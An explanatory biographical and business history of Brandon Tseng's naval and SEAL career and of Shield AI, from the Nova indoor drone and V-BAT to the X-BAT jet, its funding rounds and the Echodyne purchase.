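# Brandon Tseng: from Navy SEAL to co-founder and president of Shield AI

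## Education and Navy service

Brandon Tseng is a former officer in the SEALs, the US Navy's special operations force, and the co-founder and president of the American defence technology company Shield AI. The company makes Hivemind, software that lets an aircraft navigate and carry out a mission without a remote pilot. It also builds the V-BAT, a surveillance drone that takes off and lands vertically, and is developing the X-BAT, an uncrewed combat jet.

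Tseng spent seven years in the Navy before co-founding Shield AI in 2015. Most published accounts of those years repeat a single paragraph from *Brandon Tseng*, the profile on the company's website. Conference organisers and charities copy it with small changes, so biographies that agree may all rely on that one source. Interviews with Tseng and his brother Ryan provide fuller details.

### The Naval Academy and USS Pearl Harbor

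Tseng graduated in 2008 from the US Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland, a four-year college that trains its students as officers. They pay no tuition and in return owe at least five years of active duty. MyUSNA's *Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), an item for the Academy's alumni, lists him as "Tseng '08", which independently supports the year. The claim that he studied mechanical engineering comes from Tseng himself and Shield AI, and appears in the author note to *The Military Intelligence Shortage Rarely Discussed* (Tseng, 2026).

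Tseng had wanted to be a SEAL since boyhood, according to Elliot Ackerman's 2020 WIRED profile of the founders, *A Navy SEAL, a Quadcopter, and a Quest to Save Lives*. His first post, however, was on a ship, which is a common start because the Academy sends only a few dozen of each class's roughly 1,000 graduates straight to SEAL training. It is unclear whether Tseng asked for one of those places in 2008.

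He served on the ship as a surface warfare officer, a Navy officer qualified to help run surface ships. New officers on this path usually lead a small division of sailors, stand watches on the bridge, and learn how the ship's engines, weapons and safety systems work. They qualify by showing the captain that they can run a watch on their own.

Tseng served on USS Pearl Harbor (LSD 52). LSD stands for "landing ship, dock", a type of ship that carries Marines and their vehicles. The crew can flood a deck at the stern so that landing craft can leave from inside the hull. Tseng, a mechanical engineer, was the ship's assistant chief engineer, the deputy to the officer responsible for propulsion, electrical power and damage control (fighting fires and flooding).

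Fast Company's event speaker biography and the National Defense Industrial Association's conference biography, *Brandon Tseng*, describe the post in identical words, so they count as one source. *From Startup to Defense Tech Leader*, a separate account by Dorm Room Fund, an early investor in Shield AI, gives the same job title and also places his service on the ship before his time in the SEALs.

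### The move to the SEALs

Officers who want to leave ships for the SEALs apply to change their designation, the code for an officer's line of work. A board compares applicants' service records and fitness to fill a small number of places. The Navy generally expects these officers to finish qualifying in surface warfare before they transfer.

Accepted candidates then go to Coronado, near San Diego, for Basic Underwater Demolition/SEAL training. The course covers physical conditioning, diving and land warfare over about six months, and most entrants do not finish. Officers train alongside enlisted sailors. The best-known part is Hell Week, more than five days of almost continuous exertion on a few hours' sleep in total. Graduates spend roughly another six months on parachuting, shooting and small-unit tactics before they join a team as qualified SEALs.

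Tseng's biographies give no date for his transfer, but he had probably left Pearl Harbor by 2011. He left the Academy in 2008 and deployed once with the ship. By 2012, according to MyUSNA, he was a SEAL training for Afghanistan, and SEAL training would have taken about a year before that.

The C4 Foundation, a charity for SEAL families whose board Tseng has joined, says he served in SEAL Team 5 and SEAL Team 7. Both are based at Coronado, which is consistent with Dorm Room Fund's description of a West Coast team. The charity presumably got the team numbers from Tseng or his company. Its biography does not link either team to a particular deployment.

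A SEAL team consists of several platoons, each with about sixteen people. Junior officers usually serve as second-in-command of a platoon and later lead one. They plan and join missions and are responsible for what the platoon does, including whether it opens fire. In a 2026 Masters of Scale interview, *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, Tseng said he had made decisions about lethal force himself. His biographies don't give his rank or his exact position in the platoon.

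### Four deployments

Tseng deployed four times, once to the Arabian Gulf, once to the Pacific and twice to Afghanistan, according to *Written Statement* (Tseng, 2023), his submission to a US Senate forum on AI and national security. He called himself a former Navy SEAL in the sentence that listed them, so a reader could easily take all four for SEAL deployments.

Biographies from Fast Company and NDIA place three of Tseng's four deployments in his time with the SEALs, one to the Pacific and two to Afghanistan. They place the other, to the Persian Gulf, in his time on USS Pearl Harbor. Tseng uses the US Navy's name for the Persian Gulf, the "Arabian Gulf".

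Other accounts divide his service less clearly. *Shield AI*, a 2025 report by Wang, Yuan and Segal for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, lists two Afghan tours and further deployments "in Asia and the Pacific" as part of his SEAL service. The note at the end of *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft* (Tseng, 2026), an interview with the defence publication War on the Rocks, omits the Gulf. Neither gives a reason to doubt the more detailed version, though that version rests on a single biography.

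Tseng's own lists of his deployments give places but no years. He told Ackerman that while deployed he had watched a 2012 raid in Afghanistan live from an operations centre, so one of his two Afghan deployments was probably under way that year. It may well have been the one he was training for in 2012, if the training came early enough. The only year given for the other is 2015, in the episode description for his interview on the Shawn Ryan Show, a podcast. The description cites no source, so that date is unconfirmed. The Pacific and Gulf deployments remain undated.

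Tseng did some of his work in Afghanistan in operations centres. He told Masters of Scale that he had used Predator and Reaper drones there, which are large, remotely piloted aircraft that send back live video. He also went out on missions.

After some pressing, Tseng described one incident to Ackerman. Taliban fighters opened fire on his platoon during a shura, a meeting of local elders, and a bullet hit an eight-year-old boy in the stomach. Tseng did not call in a medical helicopter because he knew too little about what was around him in the village and feared the Taliban would shoot it down. The platoon and its Afghan partners carried the boy ten kilometres to a base, and he survived. Ackerman cites no witness other than Tseng.

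### The 2012 exercise and the danger of clearing buildings

In 2012 Tseng's team was preparing for Afghanistan by practicing how to clear a building, which means going through it room by room until no enemy fighter remains. During the exercise, someone shot him in the face with a paintball. He told MyUSNA that he had followed his training exactly and that in real combat he "would've been killed". The exercise was partly meant to teach the team that good preparation can fail against a thinking opponent.

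Much of the danger is at the door, which soldiers call the fatal funnel. Defenders inside know where the attackers have to appear and can aim there in advance. The person coming in is briefly framed in the doorway and cannot see all of the room until he is through it. A team reduces the risk by entering fast and close together, with each member covering a different part of the room, but somebody still has to go first at every door.

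He also has to identify the person in front of him almost at once. Fast Company's *How Veterans Turned Entrepreneurs Are Disrupting The Pentagon’s Weapons Program* (2017) listed what Tseng might have found behind a door in Afghanistan: a bomb, a suicide bomber, an armed fighter, an ally who looked much like one, or a frightened child. The SEAL can die if he shoots too late, or kill someone who posed no threat if he shoots too early.

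Ackerman had seen how an enemy adapts to these tactics when he led a Marine platoon in the Second Battle of Fallujah in Iraq in 2004. At first the Marines cleared each house on foot. When that proved too dangerous, they began to pull back as soon as they met an insurgent inside and bring up a tank or an armoured bulldozer to flatten the house.

The insurgents adapted by having one fighter aim at the front door while another hid beside it. The first shot the Marine who entered, and the second dragged him further inside. His comrades could not tell whether he was alive, so they could no longer destroy the house and had to fight through it to reach him.

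Tseng told a story about a 2012 raid to show that attackers who destroy a building from a distance don't know who is inside. Special operators had surrounded a house and called on the fighters inside to surrender. The fighters kept shooting, and the operators, with no other option left, called in an air strike. In the rubble, they found that the fighters had been holding a family hostage.

In each of these cases, seeing inside first would have allowed a better choice. Shield AI took on this problem first, with a small drone that scouts the inside of buildings. In *Shield AI's Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, Ryan Tseng, who had no military background, said he was shocked to learn how his brother's teams did this work. Brandon had him put on the equipment and try it.

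Tseng wrote to Ackerman that no single mission had led him to found Shield AI. He cited his entire service, including visits to friends who had lost their sight and time with the families of the dead.

### Leaving the Navy and the Harvard MBA

Tseng left the Navy in 2015 after seven years, according to MyUSNA. This is consistent with a 2008 graduation. The month he left is less certain. Fast Company reported that he teamed up with his brother in the spring of 2015, "a month after coming home", which could mean returning from a deployment or leaving the Navy.

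Around the same time, Brandon was applying to Harvard Business School. Ryan helped him rehearse for the interview and, as he told CSIS, heard the idea for the company several weeks later. According to Dorm Room Fund, Brandon applied after his service ended. That would have left him little time, since Harvard chooses most of each autumn's class by the spring, so he may well have applied while still serving.

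Tseng holds a Harvard MBA, but accounts differ on whether he earned it before or after he founded the company. Wang and colleagues write that he co-founded Shield AI in 2015 "after receiving an MBA". That order is very hard to reconcile with his career, because the Harvard MBA is a two-year, full-time course and he was in the Navy until 2015. According to Ackerman's profile, Harvard admitted him for the autumn of 2015, and the brothers had been working on the company since that spring.

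The company and the degree also overlap in Ryan Tseng's account. He told CSIS that Brandon claimed a desk at the i-lab, Harvard's workspace for new ventures, and called that "the beginning of Shield AI". His interviewer, Gregory Allen, a former Harvard graduate student, also remembered the company from the i-lab. Brandon most likely left the Navy and began work on the company within the same few months, then started at Harvard that autumn and did both at once.

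On that timetable he would have graduated in the spring of 2017, which fits a story he told Masters of Scale. While Tseng was at Harvard, Peter Levine of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said in a guest lecture that he had just invested in his "dumbest idea yet", Shield AI. Fast Company reported that investment on 3 April 2017, so if Tseng has the sequence right, he was still a student at about that time, near the end of a course he began in 2015.

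The 2017 date for Tseng's Harvard Business School degree is an inference, and it would be wrong if he took time away from his studies to run Shield AI. The school's catalogue, *Publications*, lists an October 2018 teaching case about the company by Mitchell Weiss and A.J. Steinlage, but does not give the date of his degree.

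## Founding Shield AI, 2015 to 2018

The Tseng brothers started Shield AI in 2015 with Andrew Reiter, a robotics engineer from Boston. Most of what is known about the first year comes from the three founders, mainly from interviews they gave years later, once the company had done well. Some investors have also given accounts, and Reiter's old university has published a profile of him. Government contract records begin in August 2016.

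### Brandon's idea and Ryan's doubts

In the podcast interview *Redefining Autonomy, Sibling Co-Founders, and Shield AI with Brandon Tseng* (Keen, 2024), Brandon said his move from the SEALs to drones began in 2014, after Harvard had accepted him and he knew he would be leaving the military. If he has the year right, he applied while still in the Navy. Ryan had been urging him to read about AI, and he spent much of his last deployment doing so. He decided to start a company and kept coming back to problems he had faced himself.

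He proposed to Ryan that they use the best technology from self-driving cars to protect soldiers and civilians, starting with clearing buildings. In Booz Allen's *Shield AI's Brandon Tseng Discusses AI-Powered Autonomy at Tactical Edge* (2025), he said a Naval Academy classmate who flew F-18 fighters then showed him that the idea had wider uses. A drone loses GPS and its radio link when it enters a building, and jamming over Syria was starting to cut off large military drones outdoors in the same way. Software that could fly a drone indoors without those signals might therefore later fly much bigger aircraft.

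Brandon gave Keen a different order of events, saying he first decided that AI should pilot all military aircraft within 20 years, then worked backwards to a first step. The founders settled on a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. Ryan told CSIS that nobody would have given a jet to three people in a garage.

Ryan had more business experience than his brother. He founded the wireless charging company WiPower right after university and sold it to the chip maker Qualcomm (in 2010, according to Dorm Room Fund). He then ran Qualcomm's wireless charging group for about four years, lost enthusiasm for the work and left to think about what to do next. He also started Kitchen Safe, which made a time-locking container for snacks and other temptations, and pitched it on the television show Shark Tank. Brandon told Keen that a Shield AI investor saw a rerun of the episode in 2017 and worried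 that Ryan had taken on a second company.

Ryan told CSIS that he thought Brandon's plan was an amazing mission but a "dumb business". He had sold a technology company and expected that investors would not want to hear about defence. Brandon remembers Ryan's verdict as "a crappy business idea".

Ryan told Brandon to ask a hundred strangers how serious the problem was. New companies often do this because friends tend to be polite about an idea. Brandon agreed on condition that Ryan came too. Ryan had nothing else on at the time and joined him for some of the conversations. Neither brother has said whether they reached a hundred. The size of the problem, and how little anyone was doing about it, changed Ryan's mind.

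The company gave a simpler account in a 2017 press release, which sUAS News' *Shield AI Raises $10.5 Million In Series A Funding* (2017) reproduced. In it, Ryan said that he and Reiter had "left our jobs to join Brandon". That was true of Reiter, but Ryan later said that he himself had already left Qualcomm. The release dates the founding to July 2015 and lists Ryan as chief executive, Reiter as chief technology officer, and Brandon only as a co-founder.

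### Andrew Reiter

The brothers needed someone who could build the drone. Reiter had already worked on something very similar, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Mission Next*, an alumni magazine profile. He studied chemical engineering at Northwestern, where he became interested in robotics after winning a student robot competition in 2009. He graduated in 2010 and earned a master's degree in robotics at Harvard in 2012. MyUSNA also lists the Harvard degree.

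Reiter then joined Draper, a non-profit engineering laboratory near Harvard that does much of its work for the military. He worked on navigation without GPS. He led one team that made a handheld 3D scanner and another that built a quadcopter that could explore on its own.

The Tsengs flew from San Diego to Boston to meet Reiter. They talked for eight hours, and by the end, Reiter said, they had "the loose strings of Shield AI in place". Shield AI also obtained a technology licence from Draper, so it didn't have to start from nothing. Dorm Room Fund listed the licence as one of its reasons for investing.

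Reiter was technical head for a fairly short time. Wang and colleagues write that Nathan Michael, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, replaced him in July 2018 and that Reiter stayed in other roles until 2023, when he left for ThorCon, a nuclear energy company. According to a Northwestern Engineering profile, he left in autumn 2022 but remained an adviser. That date is probably more accurate because the profile draws on an interview with Reiter. The profile also describes him as considering a move into nuclear energy, so he may have started his next job in 2023.

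### Thirty investors and a $5 million offer

The founders went to Silicon Valley in August 2015 and met 30 investors. Brandon said in Founder's Story's *He Got 30 Investor Rejections, Then Built a $2B Defense AI Company* (2026) that all 30 refused to invest. Dorm Room Fund reports 29 refusals and one $5 million offer, on the condition that Shield AI give up its military purpose. Brandon presumably counts that offer as a refusal.

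Reiter had already quit his job, partly because Ryan had assured him that they would raise the money. Ryan told Reiter that he had tried everyone he knew and this was the only offer. Ryan told CSIS that the conversation was short. Reiter said he would "rather go out of business trying to make mission impact", and they turned the money down.

Mathews's Fortune article *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield* (2025) also reports the offer and says the investor wanted a commercial company. Only Dorm Room Fund says the product was to be a selfie drone. None of these accounts names the investor, and all of them appear to rely on the founders for the story.

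It is easier to confirm that investors were avoiding defence. Peter Levine of Andreessen Horowitz told Mathews that it was "really, really uncommon, if non-existent" for venture firms to back companies that put the Pentagon first. Levine has an interest in Shield AI's reputation because he sits on its board, but he is also a venture capitalist describing his own industry.

Part of the reason was that the Pentagon tends to buy slowly, while venture investors need a few of their companies to grow very large within about a decade. Brandon told Keen that a new company cannot ask the military for $30 million before proving itself on something small. Even a working prototype may go no further. He told Booz Allen that new products often fail because the military's buying system starts from formal requirements, and no one has written one for them.

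The data company Palantir and the rocket company SpaceX were two well-known exceptions, but investors told Ryan that these didn't count because billionaires had started them. Some people in the technology industry also objected to military work on principle. Ryan's example was a letter from Google employees protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, but that was in 2018 and can't have influenced anyone in 2015. Dorm Room Fund's notes from the time record doubts about defence and a more practical worry, that the drone's battery lasted only 20 minutes.

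Dorm Room Fund invested anyway. It backs companies started by students, so Brandon's place at Harvard probably helped. Ryan told CSIS that the i-lab's staff had refused to give Brandon a desk, so he put his name tag on one. When Ryan visited, Shield AI was the only company there with its own desk. If Brandon claimed the desk as a student, the company was already under way, because the founders had by then recruited Reiter and been turned down across Silicon Valley.

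### The $800,000 of 2016

The company had about $100,000 from friends and family, and by 2016 it was running out of time. Ryan rode a bus for about eight hours from San Diego to Oakland to see David Frankel of the venture firm Founder Collective. Dorm Room Fund says the company would have been finished if Frankel had refused. Ryan stayed through dinner to argue his case, and Frankel invested.

Wang and colleagues write that Frankel signed the company's first term sheet, which set out the conditions of an $800,000 investment. Ryan gives the same amount and year, and says the money let them build the company they wanted.

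Brandon's account includes more investors. He told Founder's Story that the founders met about 25 more in 2016, that two agreed to invest, and that a third followed because the first two had. The three were Founder Collective, Homebrew and Bloomberg Beta. *Shield AI: Artificially Intelligent Systems That Save Lives* (Homebrew, 2017) confirms that Homebrew invested at this stage, but gives no amount and mixes up the brothers' names. It is unclear whether the $800,000 came from Frankel's firm alone or from all three.

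### The first contract

Shield AI's first customer was the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), now the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon had just set up to buy technology from commercial firms. Ryan told CSIS that the office's website gave no address. Brandon worked out from a reflection in a photograph on the site that the building was at Moffett Field, an airfield in Silicon Valley, and took an Uber there. He tried to walk in the front door, and the staff sent him home.

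No one outside the company seems to have confirmed this, but the time and place fit. According to DIU's annual report for 2020, the office opened in Mountain View, beside Moffett Field, in August 2015. The founders were in the area seeing investors that month.

Shield AI won the contract through a competition a year after the visit. In June 2016 DIUx, working with an Army contracting office in New Jersey, began posting problems online and inviting companies to compete to solve them. It made its first award under the new system in July. Shield AI received its award on 24 August, according to SAM Daily (2016), which republishes official notices. The company would receive a fixed $1 million for a nine-month prototype project on "Autonomous Tactical Airborne Drones".

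The agreement was an "other transaction", a contract exempt from most federal purchasing rules. It lets the military pay for a prototype quickly and suits firms that have never sold to the government. DIUx shared the project with the Naval Special Warfare Command, which mostly oversees the SEALs, according to Popular Science's *Check Out The Pentagon’s Likely New Autonomous Drone*. So Brandon's former service was one of the first buyers. The contract database HigherGov lists the competition as open to all, and nothing in the notice suggests that his connections decided it.

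The $1 million contract was larger than the $800,000 from investors, and the founders didn't have to give up any shares for it. The two sums arrived in the same year, but the founders don't say in their accounts which came first. If the contract came first, it would have made Frankel's decision much easier.

The government also extended the project's end date from May 2017 to April 2022 and committed about $22.2 million in all, according to HigherGov. Independent sources support this contract better than any other part of the company's early history.

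### Andreessen Horowitz and the 2017 round

Shield AI (2017) announced on 3 April 2017 that it had raised $10.5 million in a Series A, usually a company's first large round of venture capital. Andreessen Horowitz led the round and Levine joined the board. Homebrew, Bloomberg Beta and Founder Collective also invested. By then the company had contracts with the Department of Homeland Security as well as the Pentagon.

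Dorm Room Fund says Andreessen Horowitz was hesitant at first. Homebrew invested more because of the team than because of demand for the product. It cited Brandon's knowledge of the problem, Ryan's earlier sale to Qualcomm and Reiter's work on navigation. It also argued that the government's largest suppliers were decades old and that there was room for a new one built around robotics and AI.

The brothers' retellings make it sound more certain than it is that Levine called Shield AI his dumbest idea yet in a Harvard lecture. Brandon told Keen that he had missed the lecture and heard about the remark from classmates. When he rang Levine, Levine denied putting it that way. He said he had been talking about ideas that sound foolish until they work, such as getting into a stranger's car (Uber) or sleeping in a stranger's house (Airbnb). He said a defence company was another such idea, and that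 the founders now had to prove everyone wrong.

### The Nova

The founders spent the money on the Nova, a quadcopter that goes into a building ahead of the soldiers. Most drones at the time relied on GPS for positioning and on a person with a radio controller for steering. GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and concrete walls block much of what is left. Walls also weaken the radio link, so a pilot outside can lose control after a room or two.

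The Nova had to do both jobs itself. Its sensors measured the distance to surrounding surfaces, and its software, Hivemind, used these readings to map the space and locate the drone in it. Hivemind then chose somewhere the drone had not yet been, planned a route and flew the drone along it, updating the map on the way. DIU says the prototype headed for the unexplored space nearest the entrance and avoided fixed obstacles. It could also go through a door it had earlier marked as closed.

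The soldiers outside saw the map and live video on a ground station, with the video delayed by less than 300 milliseconds. If the radio link dropped, the drone could keep exploring, but the soldiers would lose the video. DIU's description mentions only fixed obstacles, so it doesn't show how well the prototype handled moving people.

Military units first used the Nova in the field in 2018. Wang and colleagues write that this was in the Middle East, but Brandon told Booz Allen it was in Afghanistan. The Pentagon runs operations in both from the same regional command, so Wang and colleagues may be using "Middle East" loosely. Janes, a defence publication, cites a company post that identifies the users as American and allied special operations forces. The sources all give 2018, but they may all have got the date from Shield AI.

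Shield AI has since discontinued the Nova. Ryan told Mathews that the Pentagon's budget for quadcopters was fairly small, which is why the company moved on to larger aircraft.

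## Growth and valuation of the company, 2018 to 2026

Shield AI had no aircraft bigger than its small drones, so it bought one. Ryan Tseng called the move to bigger aircraft "climbing the aviation food chain", as Cushman reported in *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward*.

### Martin UAV and Heron Systems

In 2021 Shield AI bought Martin UAV, the Texas company that made the V-BAT, and Heron Systems, a Maryland company that wrote software for air combat. Some accounts put the purchases in 2020, but Mathews dates the V-BAT purchase to 2021, and Heron was still competing under its own name in August 2020. That month its software won a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights.

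The V-BAT is about nine feet tall and stands on its tail. A propeller inside a ring-shaped duct lifts it straight up, then it tilts over and flies on its wings. It can reach 18,000 feet and stay up for 13 hours. Because it needs no runway or catapult, it can work from a small ship, which helped Shield AI win business from the Marines and the Coast Guard. The Coast Guard contract is worth $198 million, according to Shield AI. The company operates the aircraft itself under nearly all its US military contracts. Customers who buy the V-BAT outright pay about $1 million per aircraft.

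Heron brought experience with much faster aircraft. Its software had learned to fight by trial and error in a huge number of simulated dogfights. A simulator never matches a real aircraft exactly, so the next step was to test such software in the air. From December 2022, Shield AI's software flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force had modified for experiments, with safety pilots in the cockpit who could take over.

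Shield AI (2026) said in March 2026 that Hivemind had piloted 26 classes of vehicle, including F-16s, helicopters, drone boats and ground vehicles. By May the count was 30, according to *Scaling What Works, Building What's Next* (2026), a message to employees from Shield AI's chief executive, Gary Steele. The count presumably includes vehicles that Hivemind has piloted only in tests.

### The V-BAT in Ukraine

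Shield AI donated V-BATs to Ukraine's military to show that they could survive in a war, but the aircraft failed when Russian jamming cut off their GPS and radio links. Nathan Michael, the company's chief technology officer, told Mathews that these first aircraft did not have Hivemind, the software that was supposed to set the company apart.

Michael's team took about eight months to add Hivemind to the V-BAT. The aircraft could then navigate on its own, as the Nova did indoors, and no longer needed a constant link to its operator.

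The new version went through two tests in the summer of 2024. In the first, testers spent two days trying to bring it down with seven jammers. In the second, it flew a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace and found a Russian surface-to-air missile system, which the Ukrainians then hit with a rocket. Mathews saw Ukrainian documents recording that both tests succeeded, so the evidence for this recovery doesn't come only from the company.

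Shield AI later sent more than 16 V-BATs, and European allies paid for most of them. The company says they flew over 35 missions in 2025 and identified more than 200 Russian targets. That is fairly few missions for a year of war, though a single one can last a long time. In April 2025, a V-BAT spent two days about 80 kilometres inside Russian-held territory and located two headquarters and barracks used by drone operators, which Ukrainian forces then attacked.

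The same month, Russian forces struck a hangar in Kyiv where 30 Shield AI employees had been working until two weeks earlier. The head of the company's Ukrainian operations had moved them because he worried about the attention the V-BAT was getting. In August Ukraine's defence ministry made Shield AI a "verified business partner", which allows it to compete for state contracts.

Sales also grew elsewhere, with Romania, Indonesia, Japan, the Netherlands and Egypt buying V-BATs. By late 2025, Shield AI was building 200 a year near Dallas. Steele suspected that more than half of that year's business was international.

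### The 2024 accident

In 2024, while the V-BAT was recovering its reputation in Ukraine, an accident during a US Navy test damaged that reputation at home. The aircraft began to tip over, and a Navy service member who rushed to catch it grabbed the propeller by mistake and lost the tips of three fingers. Forbes reported the accident first, and Mathews later obtained a summary of the Navy's investigation through a records request.

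The phone signal at the site was poor, and the Navy found that it took 45 minutes to reach the emergency services. It also found that Shield AI's briefing packet for the flight did not give sufficient instructions for emergencies, and that the company's training on tip-overs included no practical exercises. The Navy blacked out most of its other findings before releasing the documents, so the redacted findings may include further criticism of the company or of the Navy itself.

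All V-BATs, including those already in service, were grounded for two weeks, but the commercial damage lasted longer. Ryan Tseng, then chief executive, said that "many purchasing decisions were delayed" because of the investigation, and the company blames the accident for its revenue falling $100 million short of target.

Shield AI says that an employee trained in battlefield first aid immediately treated the injured person and then arranged transport by road to the nearest medical facility. This is compatible with the Navy's 45 minutes, since first aid on the spot doesn't require a phone signal. Tseng called the Forbes story "sensationalized" and denied that the company had deeper safety problems. He attributed the accident to several small failures that happened to coincide.

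The company nevertheless added a warning to the duct around the propeller and required extensive hands-on practice in training. It later introduced a way to launch and land the V-BAT with nobody standing next to it, which is the most useful change because it removes the person from danger altogether.

In June 2026 the company defended the aircraft's record again in Shield AI's *V-BAT* (2026), an interview with Jeff Mabry, the programme's new head. Mabry said that the V-BAT had flown over 13,000 missions, was ready to fly more than 98% of the time and had passed every government audit. He also said that most V-BAT mishaps caused only minor damage, but did not say how many mishaps or injuries there had been. He put the average at more than ten flight operations a day since 2019. That would come to about 27,000 operations, about twice the number of missions, so he must be counting several operations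 per mission or using the average loosely.

### Hivemind on other companies' aircraft

Shield AI also licenses Hivemind for use on other companies' and governments' aircraft. Singapore and South Korea are customers. Hivemind brought in about 30% of revenue in the year to March 2025, and the company wants that share to reach half by 2028. Software costs little to copy once it works, and an aircraft manufacturer might buy Hivemind even if it would never buy a V-BAT.

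The largest defence contractors are Shield AI's most valuable potential customers. Ryan Tseng told Mathews that the company was working with eight of the top 25. Its engineers have put Hivemind on a General Atomics combat drone, a Kratos target drone and an Airbus helicopter. As of late 2025, these were demonstrations that earned little. Airbus hoped to deliver an autonomous version of its Lakota helicopter to the Marine Corps within a couple of years, and its director of business development said the market would grow if the helicopter worked.

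Shield AI's biggest opportunity so far has come from the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force wants more than 150 of them by the end of the decade. It chose to buy the jets and the software that flies them separately, with a standard interface between the two, so that it can replace the software without replacing the jet. Shield AI can therefore compete to supply the software without making the aircraft. By March 2026 it was test-flying its Hivemind software on a jet built by Anduril, a larger rival.

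Shield AI (2026) announced on 17 June that it had won a production contract for this software. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, six companies won places in a six-year pool of software suppliers. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, also won production options, which generally allow a buyer to place orders without obliging it to. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026) described the competition to choose the software as still going on. Anduril, one of Shield AI's two remaining rivals, also makes an aircraft that the software will fly.

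### The X-BAT

On 22 October 2025 Shield AI unveiled the X-BAT, its own combat jet. It is meant to fly more than 2,000 nautical miles with a full load and to operate without a runway or GPS. The company expected to start testing the jet in 2026 and have it ready for military operations in 2028, at a cost of about $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Shield AI Debuts Plans for New AI-Powered Fighter Jet* (2025).

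Like the V-BAT, the X-BAT takes off and lands on its tail. It uses a General Electric F110, an engine used in F-16s, with a nozzle that can point the exhaust in different directions. The exhaust has to hold the jet up and keep it balanced until it has tilted far enough for the wings to carry it. Landing reverses the process. Taking off and landing this way is much harder with a heavy jet than with a small drone, although Shield AI is reusing what it learned about guidance and control from the V-BAT.

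The US Navy is the main sponsor of the X-BAT. Shield AI (2026) announced on 8 October that the Navy had added $150 million to an existing agreement, bringing combined company and government spending on the aircraft to $400 million. Spending thus reached 40% of the company's original estimate before the aircraft's first flight. In *Prototype X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Unveiled*, Trevithick (2026) reported on 3 November that the company had shown the first full-scale prototype.

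The X-BAT had not flown by early December 2026. Steele had said a month earlier that it would fly before the end of the year. Newdick and Seck (2026), in *X-BAT VTOL “Fighter” Drone Nears First Flight*, reported on 7 December that engineers had started the engine at a test site in Kansas. The first flights will be on a tether, and Brandon Tseng told Newdick and Seck he would be happy if the first one got "two inches off the ground". The company now expects an untethered flight in February or March 2027, but Steele could still be right if a tethered flight in December counts.

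The date for military use has also moved from 2028 to 2029. Shield AI plans to begin increasing production that year, which leaves little time to fix any problems found during the flights. Tseng expects changes to the software and possibly the aircraft.

### Valuations from 2022 to 2026

Shield AI is a private company, so its published valuations come from funding rounds, when investors agree on a price for new shares. Its valuation passed $1 billion in August 2021, when the investment firm Disruptive led a $210 million round.

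| Date | Valuation | Money raised | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $2.3 billion | $165 million, including debt | Snowpoint Ventures |
| October 2023 | $2.7 billion | $200 million | US Innovative Technology Fund |
| By April 2024 | $2.8 billion | A further $300 million in the same round | Not named |
| March 2025 | $5.3 billion | $240 million | Not named; L3Harris and Hanwha Aerospace took part |
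| Later in 2025 | $5.6 billion | A further $300 million | Not named |
| March 2026 | $12.7 billion | $1.5 billion in new shares, plus $500 million in preferred equity | Advent International and JPMorganChase; Blackstone for the preferred equity |
| 5 November 2026 (announced, not closed) | $28.8 billion | $1 billion in new shares, $1 billion in structured equity, $500 million in debt | Disruptive and Innovation X Capital; Blackstone; JPMorgan |

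Two of the investors in March 2025 were defence manufacturers, L3Harris of the United States and Hanwha Aerospace of South Korea (Bloomberg, *Drone Defense Startup Shield AI Lands $5.3 Billion Valuation*, 2025). Both build the kind of equipment that Hivemind might run on.

The $12.7 billion valuation from March 2026 is post-money, meaning that it includes the $1.5 billion investors had just paid for new shares. Bloomberg's *Defense Startup Shield AI Nabs $2 Billion at $12.7 Billion Value* (2026) confirms this. The company was therefore valued at $11.2 billion before the round, and the buyers' stake is about 12% ($1.5 billion divided by $12.7 billion).

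In the actual round, existing investors such as Snowpoint and Disruptive also bought shares, so the 12% did not all go to newcomers. Shares in a company like this also usually don't all have the same value. Investors in late rounds often have the right to get their money back first if the company is sold at a low price, which makes their shares worth more than an employee's. In that case, a valuation that prices every share like the newest ones is too high.

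Blackstone's $500 million investment also makes it harder to work out Shield AI's value before the funding. Blackstone bought preferred equity, which SiliconANGLE's *Defense startup Shield AI raises $2B, acquires flight simulation company Aechelon* (2026) explains as shares that also pay an annual dividend. The article applies the $12.7 billion valuation to the whole $2 billion raised, which would put the earlier value at $10.7 billion. The company's own release applies the valuation only to the other $1.5 billion and describes Blackstone's return as fixed, so $11.2 billion is probably the better figure. Blackstone also agreed to lend up to $250 million later.

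Part of the money was for buying Aechelon, a company whose flight simulators the US military uses to train pilots. Shield AI wanted to use the simulators to train Hivemind. It has since completed the purchase, according to Pulse 2.0's *Shield AI Completes Acquisition Of Aechelon Technology*.

### The Echodyne deal

By September 2026, Shield AI was discussing another funding round at a valuation of $20 billion or more, according to The Information's *Defense Startup Shield AI in Talks for Valuation*, which relied on one unnamed person. The valuation announced on 5 November was far higher and came with a much larger purchase.

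Shield AI agreed to buy Echodyne, a company near Seattle that makes compact radars for detecting and tracking drones. The price is up to $5.3 billion, as Bishop and Cook (2026) reported in *Shield AI to buy Bill Gates-backed radar maker Echodyne...*, with $4.8 billion due at closing and up to $500 million more if Echodyne meets performance targets (Stanciuc, 2026, *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation*). Steele also wants to sell the radars outside the military, for example to protect sports events. Until now, all the company's end users have been governments.

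The purchase is expected to close in early 2027. The $2.5 billion of new funding goes ahead only if the purchase does, so the $28.8 billion valuation that investors have agreed to is conditional until then. The new funding covers only about half of the $4.8 billion. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, such as the company's existing cash or shares given to Echodyne's owners.

Because the funding depends on the purchase, investors are probably valuing the two companies together. If so, around $5 billion of the increase since March comes from adding Echodyne, and the existing business has risen in value by less than the headline increase. Stanciuc's figure of $5.4 billion in equity raised to date matches the earlier totals only if it already includes the $2 billion that depends on the purchase closing.

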